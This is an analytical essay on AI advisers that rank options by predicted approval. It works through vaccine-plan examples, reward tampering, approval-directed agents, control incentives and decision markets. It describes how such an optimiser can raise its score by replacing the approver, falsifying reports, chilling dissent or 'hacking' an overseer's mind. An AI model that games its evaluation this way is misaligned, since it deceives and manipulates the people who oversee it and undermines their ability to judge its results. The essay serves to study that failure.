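# Decisions that raise measured approval by changing who approves or what they believe

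## AI advisers that predict whether a leader will approve

An approval-predicting adviser is an AI system that helps a leader, such as a president, a minister or the head of a company, choose among options by forecasting how someone will later judge each one. The idea combines two older ones. Writers on AI and government have proposed giving politicians an AI that forecasts the political results of their policies, and AI safety researchers have proposed agents that take whichever action a human supervisor would rate most highly.

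Suppose a president must decide how to get a vaccine against a new disease. The government can wait for ordinary trials, pay factories to start production before the trials finish, or run challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to get results sooner. The president's staff choose a date two years away on which to ask the president, "Do you approve of the decision?" The AI estimates the probability of a yes for each plan if the president adopts it. It estimates 50% for waiting, 62% for early production and 71% for challenge trials, so it recommends challenge trials. If the president follows that recommendation, anyone can later compare the president's recorded answer with the 71% estimate, but the other two estimates can't be checked because those plans were never carried out.

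The adviser picks the option *a* with the highest P(approval at date *T* | *a*). Traders in a prediction market could supply these probabilities by betting on each option.

The *approver* is the person or body whose verdict is recorded at review. This may not be the person who made the decision. For example, if "the president" is asked to review a decision after an election, a different person may answer than the one who made it. *Measured approval* is the recorded verdict, which may not reflect the approver's private opinion or the quality of the decision. *Predicted approval* is the adviser's forecast of measured approval if the leader takes a given option.

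### Why a leader would want one

Political goals are hard to write down. A president wants a vaccine that arrives soon, is safe and affordable, and doesn't cause a scandal that puts people off vaccines for a decade. Hardly any president could say how much extra risk they would accept to get it a week sooner. When the president approves or disapproves of the result, that verdict takes all these goals into account without the president having to spell out their weights. The verdict is also given on a set review date, so the adviser's prediction can be scored then, even if people argue for decades about whether the policy was wise.

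Leaders already care about approval, and the fullest case for this kind of advice starts from that fact. Carl Shulman, who researches the long-run effects of advanced AI, made the case in a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In his version, the electorate approves or disapproves by voting, and the AI tells a president which policies would help re-election.

Shulman uses the Covid-19 pandemic as an example. Early on, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) botched its own test for the virus while stopping anyone else from testing. Shulman argues that an adviser that could forecast how the spread of the disease would damage the president's chances would have given him a reason to overrule the agency. Later in 2020, Donald Trump wanted a vaccine before the election. In Shulman's sketch, a capable AI asked how to maximise his chances would have told him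 that the timetable was too slow and that challenge trials could bring the vaccine forward by months. It would also have identified what was going to delay the work, such as quibbles over which version of the virus to give the volunteers, or a commission that went home for the weekend instead of deciding three days sooner. Some of the fixes in the sketch involve replacing particular members of staff.

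Shulman expects AI advisers to improve policy partly because leaders already want results that are popular or that work, so they can act on good advice without first persuading everyone else to believe it. Having allies build or audit the AI gives them grounds to trust it. Shulman also expects the AI to ease a shortage of trusted experts. A president who wants a vaccine quickly can't personally oversee every office where the plan might get stuck, and can't hire enough trusted experts to do it.

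Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for mass production of vaccines in advance, was large by historical standards, but Shulman thinks spending ten times as much or more would have been worth it. Politicians hold back from such bets because a useless vaccine would embarrass them, while they get little blame for moving at the usual speed. If the AI's advice is public and has a good record, a politician who followed it can point to it when a sensible gamble fails, and one who ignored it looks worse.

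The vaccine example makes the argument look stronger than it is, though, because Trump's interest happened to match the public's. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that the Democrats, running against an incumbent, could have asked their own AI how to slow the vaccine down. Shulman replied that activists, elites and much of the public would find such sabotage horrible. But he granted that politicians sometimes cause failures on purpose when they expect voters to blame somebody else, and mentioned the accusation that Republicans in Congress created gridlock under Barack Obama and then campaigned against it.

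If voters could reliably judge whether they were better off than four years earlier, politicians would have a steady reason to make them better off. The incentive would be better still if voters could also separate the harm done by a hurricane from the harm done by a poor response. Shulman thinks that even 5% of voters choosing on this basis could have an enormous effect. That seems right, but it depends on voters being able to make these judgments, and an AI's skill at forecasting approval doesn't guarantee that they can.

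Shulman describes a case where the condition fails badly. A ruling party scores its officials on loyalty and has an AI maximize the scores. People who can really believe the party line score best, and later decisions are made by successors whom the apparatus has "to some extent driven mad".

### Approval on reflection and approval in two years' time

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, became interested in approval while looking for something safer than giving a powerful machine a goal. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes a human, Hugh, who oversees an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates "the expected rating Hugh would give each action if he considered it at length" and takes the action with the highest estimate. A later, more compact version, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, has the agent maximise how good its operator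 would consider the action "upon reflection".

For a machine that can handle questions in ordinary language, Christiano's question is how Hugh would rate the action from 0 to 1 if he understood the current situation and had a few hours to decide. The rating is hypothetical, so Hugh can spend the day on the beach while Arthur predicts it.

This approach works without anyone defining Hugh's goals. The designers also don't have to decide beforehand what Arthur should do in situations they never imagined, since Arthur will do whatever Hugh would most approve of when they arise. Christiano expects mistakes to do less damage than they would in a machine built to pursue a goal. If the goal is slightly wrong, such a machine can pursue it better by hiding the error and working against its owners. If Hugh rates lazily, Arthur just does lazy work, and somebody notices.

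Christiano's account also shows why the rating scale matters. Arthur has to decide whether to drive over a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, Arthur drives across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. Hugh can prevent this by rating a collapse far lower than a needless detour. A president who answers only yes or no on the review date can't make that distinction. An adviser that ranks plans by their chance of approval will therefore prefer a plan with a 71% chance to one with a 62% chance, even if disapproval would mean a catastrophe under the first plan and mild disappointment under the second.

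Approval-direction and the president's adviser both rank options by forecast approval, but they forecast different judgments. Christiano's approval-direction uses what Hugh would say about an action after a few hours' thought, given the situation as it is now. The president's adviser uses what an office-holder will actually say in two years, after the decision has affected the country, the government and the office-holder.

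In a *foresight evaluation*, the evaluator judges a decision's predicted consequences before anyone carries it out. In a *hindsight evaluation*, people judge the decision afterwards, while living with its consequences. The adviser makes its forecast in advance, but it forecasts a hindsight evaluation.

A good reason to prefer hindsight is that foresight evaluations are only as good as the evaluator's picture of the future. Christiano accepts this limitation: a chess-playing Arthur would make the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the good moves. Worse, someone who wants a high rating can manipulate that picture. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the foresight and hindsight values as weighted averages of a person's utility across possible states of the world. The foresight value weights each state by how likely the person thinks it is after talking to the AI,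 while the hindsight value takes its weights from a separate model of the world, which can be kept independent of what the AI said.

They then trained small chatbots to advise simulated shoppers. Only the chatbot could see the full table of product features. A chat scored −1 if the shopper bought a product that missed their requirement, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1, depending on the price, if the product met it. When training used the ratings that shoppers gave at the end of the chat, satisfaction rose while the true score fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none of them did. When shoppers saw a simulated result of the purchase before rating, satisfaction and the true score rose together. A language model played the shoppers in training, but a study with human participants also favoured the version trained on hindsight ratings. It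 matters here that the buyer wants the same resolution when rating the television as when asking for advice.

The reason to prefer foresight is that the evaluator can change. Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, explains this with an earlier comparison by the researcher Abram Demski. If an AI maximises the output of a human's evaluation, it can raise that output by manipulating the human. If the AI instead has the human as they are today judge its plans, a plan to brainwash them scores badly because they dislike it. Byrnes thinks the idea is worth rescuing but has no finished method for building it. A working system would consider billions of plans, too many for a person to inspect, so it would need a learned model of the person, which may be wrong. Today's human also may not understand an advanced plan well enough to judge it.

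### How well AI can forecast

When Shulman gave the interview in 2024, the few attempts to make language models forecast world events had not gone well. But on 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, hundreds of entrants took part, and the winner's developer spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system.

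*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots, a stiffer test than the cup, where not all the human entrants are among the best in the world. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still finished individually above every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best long-run records. For that comparison, the institute had to extrapolate from human forecasts made in 2024.

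Cost matters as much as accuracy because an adviser needs a separate forecast for every option. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the AI firm FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A president's office could get forecasts for hundreds of variants of a plan in an afternoon.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the near future; the Metaculus Cup, for example, runs for four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI firm Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an edge on questions that take years to settle, though good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously. Shulman gives a reason why such forecasts are hard to learn. A developer can train a model on what happened to a million workers over a year and get nearly a million separate lessons. Recessions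 have only one history, and its events are connected, so correcting a model's forecast of the 2008 recession also reveals what happened to unemployment.

Forecasting a leader's verdict several years ahead is much more like forecasting the recession than forecasting the workers. There are few heads of government, they make few decisions of this size, and what one of them thinks in two years will depend on wars, markets and elections that the adviser must also forecast. Developers can partly make up for the shortage of cases by giving a bot only the data available at some past date and scoring it on what happened next, but the number of past cases is still limited. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI firm Preseen, suggests in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the real challenge may now be working out how to use accurate forecasts.

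A decision can raise the measured approval that an AI adviser predicts without improving results, by changing who holds the office on the review date, what that person believes, or what critics dare to say. An adviser that simply recommends the option with the highest predicted approval may therefore favor one that wins over, misleads or replaces the judge, even when another option would produce better results.

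## How a worse decision can get higher predicted approval

Because someone else may be president by the review date, predicted approval is a sum over everyone who might hold the office then:

P(approval | *a*) = Σ P(*i* holds office | *a*) × P(*i* approves | *i* holds office, *a*)

To score option *a*, the adviser takes each possible approver *i* and multiplies the chance that *i* holds office if the leader chooses *a* by the chance that *i* then approves. The score is the sum of these products. The choice of option affects both chances, and *i* can approve without accurately understanding the results.

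The gap between two options' scores can have four parts. The *quality effect* is the difference that better or worse results would make if the same people judged both options on honest evidence. The *composition effect* comes from different people judging the options. The *belief effect* comes from showing or telling the same people something different. The *reporting effect* comes from people stating more approval than they feel. A leader who wants a good vaccine programme cares about the quality effect, but the score adds all four together.

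### Four vaccine plans

Suppose that either an ally or a rival of today's president will hold the office on the review date. The ally approves with probability 0.9 after an apparent success and 0.5 after an apparent failure. For the rival, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1.

Plan A has a 0.7 chance of success, leaves the election at even odds and comes with honest reports. The ally would approve of it with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, and the rival with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. Predicted approval is 0.5 × 0.78 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.615.

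The other three plans have a 0.4 chance of success. Plan B puts the factories in marginal districts instead of near the skilled workers, which hurts production but raises the ally's chance of holding office to 0.9. If reports are honest, the ally approves of such a plan with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66, and the rival with probability 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. Plan B's predicted approval is therefore 0.9 × 0.66 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.624, still slightly higher than plan A's.

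Plan C leaves the election at even odds but lets the programme's managers write the official results. They report four in five failures as successes, so the approver sees a success with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88. That raises the ally's chance of approving to 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.852 and the rival's to 0.88 × 0.6 + 0.12 × 0.1 = 0.540. C scores the average of the two, 0.696. Plan D combines the marginal districts with the managers' reports and scores 0.9 × 0.852 + 0.1 × 0.540 = 0.821.

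The best plan comes last. To find the quality effect, give B, C and D the same election odds and honest reports as A. All three then score 0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.48, which is 0.135 below A. They make up the difference in other ways:

| Plan | Quality effect | Composition effect | Belief effect | Reporting effect | Total gap from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −0.135 | +0.144 | 0 | 0 | +0.009 |
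| C | −0.135 | 0 | +0.216 | 0 | +0.081 |
| D | −0.135 | +0.144 | +0.197 | 0 | +0.206 |

For D, the split between the composition effect and the belief effect depends on the order of the calculation. The table's figures come from changing the election odds first and then the reports. Changing the reports first would give a belief effect of 0.216 and a composition effect of 0.125, with the same total. The two effects overlap because false reports raise the ally's approval less, since the ally forgives many failures anyway.

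The reporting effect is zero throughout the example because everyone says what they think. Suppose instead that a plan as weak as B did not change the election or the reports but made it risky to express disapproval. Private approval would be 0.48. If just over a quarter of the people who privately disapproved said they approved, the plan would have higher reported approval than A.

Plan D's score hardly depends on whether the vaccine works. The approver says yes with probability 0.788 if D fails, but only 0.75 if A succeeds. An adviser comparing scores would therefore prefer a version of D that was certain to fail over an honest plan that was certain to succeed. Raising the probability of success by ten percentage points adds 4.5 points to A's predicted approval but only 0.8 points to D's.

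In the example, the vaccine's success has no effect on the election. In reality, a working vaccine would probably help the president's side, so good results can produce part of a composition effect. Shulman's case for these advisers relies on that link, but marginal districts can also help the president's side.

### Why search finds these plans without any wish to manipulate

An adviser that maximises predicted approval can recommend a worse decision without wanting to keep anyone in office or deceive anyone. The score doesn't show where the approval came from, so the adviser ranks a plan that reaches 0.7 through false reports equally with one that reaches 0.7 through good results.

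*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the same problem in a system that recommends content and is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. The system can improve its score by predicting more accurately or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. Inflammatory articles, for instance, may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away, which changes who is clicking (the composition effect). They may also change what a given reader finds interesting (the belief effect). The designers care how the system improves its score, but they haven't specified this in its objective.

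*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to compression. A score reduces a complicated goal to one number, so very different behaviours can get the same score. For example, a careless grader may give equal marks to a valid proof and a fabricated argument. Optimisation then favours whichever behaviour earns high marks more easily.

Getting good results is often a harder way to raise approval than changing who approves or what they believe. In the vaccine example, even a plan that was certain to succeed would score only 0.75 with even election odds and honest reports, and raising the chance of success by the last few points might take a scientific breakthrough. Moving the factories and changing who writes the reports takes two administrative decisions, which together bring the score to 0.821 even though the vaccine gets worse.

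Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an optimiser can exploit an evaluator's weakness without any representation of it, because repeatedly keeping the outputs that score well increasingly favours those that benefit from the weakness. In one commercial system Wahi describes, an automated process repeatedly revised the instructions for a language model that looked for defects. After one revision adopted vocabulary the automated judge favoured, the judge's pass rate for the model's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision at identifying defects didn't change.

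The revised instructions in that example exploited a weakness the judge already had. Plans B, C and D go further, because they change who judges or what the judge knows. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) distinguishes exploiting a badly specified reward from tampering with the process that produces it. A tampering agent changes its objective to fit the world instead of working to achieve the objective it was given. The paper's examples include an agent that manipulates its user into giving feedback that raises its reward without helping the user, and one that stops the user from giving feedback at all.

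*Approval directed agents* also warns that Hugh may rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent that maximises his approval might find and take those actions. Christiano hoped to avoid this by having Hugh's approval govern the agent's internal steps as well, so that the agent would never look for Hugh's mistakes. An adviser that sorts plans by their final score lacks that protection.

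Checking the adviser for bad intentions would therefore miss the problem. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) sums up earlier work on such failures by saying that the gap between a measure and the real goal is a property of the measure, whatever the optimiser intends. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) similarly separates incentives from intent. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training, but it has intent only if it reasons or plans about how the behaviour affects its objective. A simple ranking program could recommend plan D without such intent. A more capable adviser might make the problem worse by working out that a friendly successor would approve and designing plans with that in mind.

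### The causal paths and the incentive to control them

*Causal influence diagrams* show where such incentives can arise. Their arrows run from causes to effects and connect an agent's decision to its utility, the quantity it maximises. For the president's adviser, the decision is the choice of plan and the utility is a recorded yes. The plan affects the verdict along four paths. The first runs through whether the vaccine works, which affects what the approver sees. The second runs through who wins the election, because the winner gives the verdict. The third runs through the officials who write the reports and what the approver believes after reading them. The fourth runs through what happens to people who say no, which affects what they dare to put on record.

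Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use diagrams like this to define an *instrumental control incentive*. Let *U* be the agent's utility, *X* something its decision might affect, and *X_d* the value *X* would take if the agent made decision *d*. The agent has the incentive if, for every optimal policy,

E[*U* with *X* set to *X_d* | what the agent knows] ≠ E[*U* | what the agent knows].

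The calculation keeps the optimal decision and changes only *X*, setting it to the value it would have had under another decision. If this changes expected utility, the agent's choice affects its utility partly by influencing *X*.

The adviser's optimal choice among the four vaccine plans is D. If the ally and the rival had the same even odds under D as under A, with everything else about D unchanged, D's score would drop from 0.821 to 0.696, so the adviser has a control incentive over who holds office. If D kept its favourable election odds but the managers reported honestly, its score would drop to 0.624, so the adviser also has a control incentive over the reports.

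The earlier paper *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains more simply that for an agent to have a control incentive over *X*, controlling *X* must be both useful to the agent and possible for it. For example, a lecturer who wants good test results is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Putting it online changes attendance, which changes the results, so the lecturer has a control incentive over attendance. Student illness also changes attendance, but the lecturer can't affect illness and so has no control incentive over it.

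In a diagram with one decision, a control incentive over *X* is possible if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to the utility. For example, if plan D happened to bankrupt a drug company, the adviser would have no control incentive over the company unless what happened to the company affected the verdict. Because this condition depends only on the arrows, designers can check for possible incentives before they know any probabilities.

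The check also finds a control incentive over the vaccine's success, which the president wants, so people still have to decide which paths are acceptable. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a diagram can't show which of two incentives is stronger and that whoever draws it must already know the causal relationships. Designers can sometimes choose an objective that blocks an unwanted path, for instance by rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the original user predicts.

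### Christiano's two ways of affecting approval

Christiano faced a similar objection when he proposed approval-directed agents. In one version of the proposal, on Arbital, an agent called Arthur learns from examples to predict the ratings of a human called Hugh. Hugh can enter ratings later, including for actions Arthur didn't take. Christiano writes that Arthur, like AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses actions to maximise future reward, would eventually learn that approval means whatever Hugh types in. But unlike AIXI, Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments".

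A reader objected that this version of Arthur looked just like AIXI planning one step ahead. If Arthur could seize the terminal where Hugh enters ratings and give himself full marks, he would predict full marks for seizing it. He could also get full marks by showing Hugh an argument that made Hugh adopt alien values and approve of Arthur.

Christiano replied that an action can affect approval by being the one Arthur chooses or by changing the ratings that all the actions would get. One-step AIXI counts both effects, while Arthur counts only the first. Suppose action X would make Hugh raise every rating by 0.2, but Hugh would always rate action Y 0.1 higher than X. An agent that maximises the rating it receives chooses X, because the 0.2 rise is larger than Y's 0.1 advantage. Arthur chooses Y, because Y gets the higher rating whether or not Hugh has raised his ratings.

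The defence gets weaker when manipulation changes which action Hugh prefers. Suppose Arthur can do nothing or hack Hugh's mind. Normal Hugh would rate doing nothing 0.8 and hacking 0.1. Hacked Hugh would rate doing nothing 0.2 and hacking 1. The reward maximiser compares normal Hugh's 0.8 for doing nothing with hacked Hugh's 1 for hacking, so it hacks him. Arthur doesn't know whether normal or hacked Hugh will enter the ratings, so he averages each action's two possible ratings, weighted by how likely he thinks he is to hack Hugh. With these numbers, he does nothing if he puts that chance below about 47% and hacks Hugh if he puts it higher, so his prediction about his own behaviour can be self-fulfilling.

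Christiano accepted that it was hard to know what Arthur would do in such a case, and that learning from examples was a much weaker version of the proposal. He put more trust in two other protections: giving Arthur so few actions that none is likely to amount to an attack, and asking how Hugh would rate an action if it didn't happen.

The president's adviser is more like the reward maximiser than like Arthur. It forecasts how the president in office after plan D will judge plan D, and how the president in office after plan A will judge plan A. It doesn't use one president's judgment for both plans, so its forecasts include both of the effects Christiano describes. His reply therefore doesn't defend the adviser, even if it defends Arthur.

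### Longer lists and better forecasts

Considering more plans can improve the adviser's choice at first and then make it worse. Suppose staff draft plans, and the adviser scores them and always recommends the one with the highest score. Of every 200 drafts, 199 leave the election at even odds and come with honest reports. These ordinary plans have chances of success spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8. The other draft works like plan D, whether or not its author intended it to.

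| Drafts scored | Average predicted approval of the recommended plan | Average chance that it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 15 | 66% | 74% |
| 300 | 78% | 49% |

With 15 drafts, the adviser usually finds a good ordinary plan. With 300, there is a 78% chance that at least one draft works like D, and any such draft has higher predicted approval than every ordinary plan. As the number of drafts grows, the chosen plan's predicted approval keeps rising, but its chance of success falls below that of a draft picked at random. An office can now get forecasts for hundreds of plans in an afternoon, so 300 drafts is a realistic number.

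Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study this kind of selection when a language model writes several answers and a scoring model picks one. Under some mathematical assumptions about the scores, they prove that as the number of answers grows, true quality either rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once. So a longer list isn't always worse. If every draft in the vaccine example were ordinary, scoring more of them could only help.

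They attribute the rise and fall to the winner's curse. The highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated the item's value, and similarly, the highest-scoring answer is often one the scoring model has overrated. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that in models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, selection also increasingly favours candidates with overoptimistic scores as the number of candidates grows. To keep a single overestimate from deciding the outcome, the study tested choosing at random among 75 candidates, with better odds for higher scores, but this helped only modestly.

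Better forecasts should reduce the winner's curse, but they wouldn't help here because the adviser's 0.821 for plan D is already accurate. If many presidents adopted such plans, about 82% of their verdicts would be a yes, and the adviser would earn an excellent forecasting record. Random selection that favours higher scores wouldn't help much either. Plan A has the lowest score of the four, so it would be chosen less than a quarter of the time.

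It matters whether a bad recommendation comes from an error in forecasting approval or from using approval as the target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists several mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once people optimise it. The easiest mechanism to deal with seems to be an imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a high score. Discounting might correct an overoptimistic forecast of approval, but it won't make approval measure the quality of the plan.

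Better forecasts can even cause the bad recommendation. Suppose an adviser can predict whether a vaccine will work, but not who will win elections or whether managers will report honestly. It assumes even election odds and honest reports for every plan, predicts approval of 0.48 for each of B, C and D, and recommends A. If it learns to forecast elections, it switches to B. If it also learns to predict what the managers will report, it switches to D. Its approval forecasts become more accurate with each change, but the recommended plan's chance of success falls from 0.7 for A to 0.4 for both B and D.

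Measurements on weaker systems may not show how bad this can get. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measures how true quality changes as a language model is optimized more strongly for an imperfect score. It warns that its curves may not hold for systems that can actively manipulate whatever scores them, which the models in its experiments were too weak to do.

### When the problem stays small

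An adviser that ranks five plans written by people is much safer than one that searches thousands of its own. If one draft in 200 works like D, five drafts have only a 2.5% chance of including one. Staff can also read all five and ask why the factories are in marginal districts. Screening still helps with a longer list, but the benefit disappears as the list grows. If readers caught nine in ten of the plans like D, the adviser could score 300 drafts and still recommend plans with about a 74% chance of success. With 3,000 drafts, that chance would fall back to about 49%. The plans like D that remain may also be harder to catch, because a plan can change an election without mentioning it.

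If the review is moved to before the next election, a plan can't gain approval by influencing who wins. But less is known about the vaccine at that point, so the approver depends more on official reports, and false reports may be more effective at raising approval.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, also reach a mixed conclusion about short planning horizons. A short horizon rules out kinds of influence that take many steps and leaves less time for influence to increase reward, but it can also leave out the long-run downsides. A recommender that plans only one step ahead may choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can take account of users losing trust in its recommendations.

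Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob shows that an AI's incentive to influence someone depends on when that person's ratings are taken, as well as on the number of steps. The AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Before the change, he rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, and afterwards at +100. If the AI adds up his ratings as he gives them, the first exposure subtracts 100 and each later one adds 100, so the total is positive only over three or more steps. If the AI instead uses the ratings Bob would give at the end, the total is positive even with one step. Carroll and colleagues say that this kind of objective gives an AI "carte blanche" to influence people. The president's adviser also uses a final rating, so an earlier review can't by itself remove the incentive to influence.

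An approver who is hard to replace or mislead helps most. Carroll, Chan and colleagues expect that systems that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, and that systems that can do so only with difficulty will have one much less often. Plan B beats plan A only if it raises the ally's chance of holding office above 0.875, and plan C beats plan A only if the managers pass off more than half of all failures as successes. Competitive elections and independent statisticians might keep both plans below those levels.

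Smaller shifts can be enough when combined. A plan with a 0.4 chance of success that raised the ally's chance of holding office to 0.7 would score 0.552. If it instead disguised three in ten failures, it would score 0.561. Both scores are lower than A's, but a plan that did both would score 0.629 and beat A. An election monitor and a statistics office that each looked only for large abuses could both miss it.

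## Conditional forecasts, causal forecasts and approval as a condition

The vaccine calculations assumed that the adviser knew what each plan would cause. A forecaster can easily end up estimating instead how often presidents who adopt similar plans approve afterwards. Presidents who order challenge trials may be people who rarely regret anything. Challenge trials would then get a high score based on their approval, which would mislead a president who worries a lot.

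A *conditional forecast* is the probability of an outcome given that someone takes a decision, whatever led them to take it. A *causal forecast* is the probability of the outcome if someone makes the decision happen without changing its other causes. Statisticians write the first as P(outcome | decision) and the second as P(outcome | do(decision)).

The difference matters for *decision markets*, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 as a way to turn forecasts into decisions. People bet on what will happen under each option. Suppose the chair of Tesla's board is deciding whether to fire Elon Musk. She opens two markets on the share price in six months. The first refunds every bet unless the board fires Musk, and the second refunds every bet unless he stays. If traders bet on a higher price in the first market than in the second, she has a reason to fire him. In *futarchy*, Hanson's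 name for a form of government built on this idea, voters decide how to measure welfare and the government adopts whichever policies traders expect to raise it. If traders bet on the president's later verdict instead of the share price, the market does the same job as the approval-predicting adviser.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), objected that such markets give only conditional forecasts. Because of the refunds, traders in the first market win or lose money only in worlds where the board fires Musk, so they have to consider what else is true in those worlds. Dynomight's later *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives an example in which the chair is rumoured to hate Musk and want to ruin him. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true, and she may go on to damage Tesla as well. Traders would therefore bet on a low price after a firing,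 even if they thought any replacement would run the company better.

### A pause that seems to cause disasters

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* (2026) gives an example of conditional forecasts that shouldn't be read as causal ones. Its author asked Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, for the chance that an event caused mainly by AI would do more than $1 billion of damage. The model's answer was 62% if the United States legislated a pause in frontier AI training before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. The model had put the chance of the law passing at 1.5%, and reasoned that a government so hostile to regulation would pass it only after some great shock. The same shock would make the damage likely. Someone who read the two answers as causal forecasts would wrongly conclude that the pause itself makes such damage almost eight times as likely.

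These forecasts could arise even if the pause had no effect. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a shock has a 3% chance of happening. Congress passes the pause 44% of the time after a shock and 0.2% of the time otherwise. Disaster has a 70% chance of happening after a shock and a 7% chance otherwise, whether or not there is a pause. The pause then has a 1.5% chance of passing, and 87% of the worlds where it passes have had a shock. Disaster happens in 62% of the worlds with a pause and 8% of those without one. But because the pause has no effect, anyone who could impose or block it would face a 9% chance of disaster either way.

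FutureSearch thinks a forecaster can give causal answers when four conditions hold:

- One particular person makes the decision. With a committee, the forecaster starts to reason about what would push its members into agreement.
- That person supplies the relevant context.
- The decision comes soon, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess how the world will change first.
- The decision is hard to reverse. Otherwise the forecast has to cover a chain of later decisions too.

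FutureSearch then instructs its forecaster to imagine being in the room with the decision maker and to treat each alternative as a separate hypothetical. The firm sells this method, and its evidence for it is thin. It cites the track record of the underlying forecaster, not of the method. Its evidence for the causal answers is its own impression, from reading the forecaster's reasoning, that they are as good as a great human adviser's. It also admits that it didn't fix the example of the pause. Still, the four conditions are sensible, and a president choosing a vaccine plan comes close to meeting them all.

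### Whether decision markets can be repaired

Hanson has acknowledged a version of the problem since 1999 and calls it decision selection bias. In Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias*, traders know only roughly what a company's shares would be worth if its chief executive were kept or dumped, while the board will know the exact values when it decides. The price in each market therefore averages over only the cases where that market's option turns out better. Comparing these prices can favour keeping the executive even when the traders' information favours dumping. Hanson built the example as a worst case and found the problem rare across other patterns of correlation.

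According to Hanson, the bias arises only when someone makes the decision using information that arrived after traders set the prices. To try to prevent this, Hanson proposes letting insiders trade freely, so that prices reflect what they know, and having the organisers announce the time of the decision just beforehand.

Dynomight's best-known counterexample uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance). The organiser will flip whichever coin has the more expensive contract, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund the bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B if they expect somebody to find out which way it lands. If it always lands heads, its price will rise and they'll collect, and if it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will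 flip A, and they'll get their money back.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction-market site Manifold, ran the experiment there. The truth about coin B was to be revealed 24 hours before the market closed. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders pushed coin B to about 90%.

That result does limited damage because nobody had to act on the 90%. By the close, traders knew what coin B was, and the market could pick the right coin. Dynomight's second version is harder to dismiss. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1, the organiser settles the market at once, and on a 2, the organiser reveals whether coin B always lands heads. Either event is equally likely to come first. If the market settles first, the organiser flips B. If the reveal comes first, the organiser flips B only if it always lands heads. A contract on B is therefore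 worth 0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59), or 74 cents, against 60 cents for A. Half the time, the organiser flips the worse coin because its price is higher.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that prices are badly biased in both versions. For the second, he proposes running a new market shortly before each time the organiser might decide, and letting traders bet on waiting as well as on either coin.

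Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts can't solve the problem. Suppose a market refunds all bets when the final price falls below a threshold, and two traders disagree only about what would happen in that case. Both expect the same return from the same bet under any payout rule, so their bets can't reveal the disagreement. A reader of Dynomight's post replied that a market can rank the best option first even when its other prices are wrong. A trader whose own bid pushes an option into first place can't assume that someone else has found good news about it, and so has to bid what they believe. This seems right for the last trader to bid, but much less clear for earlier bidders.

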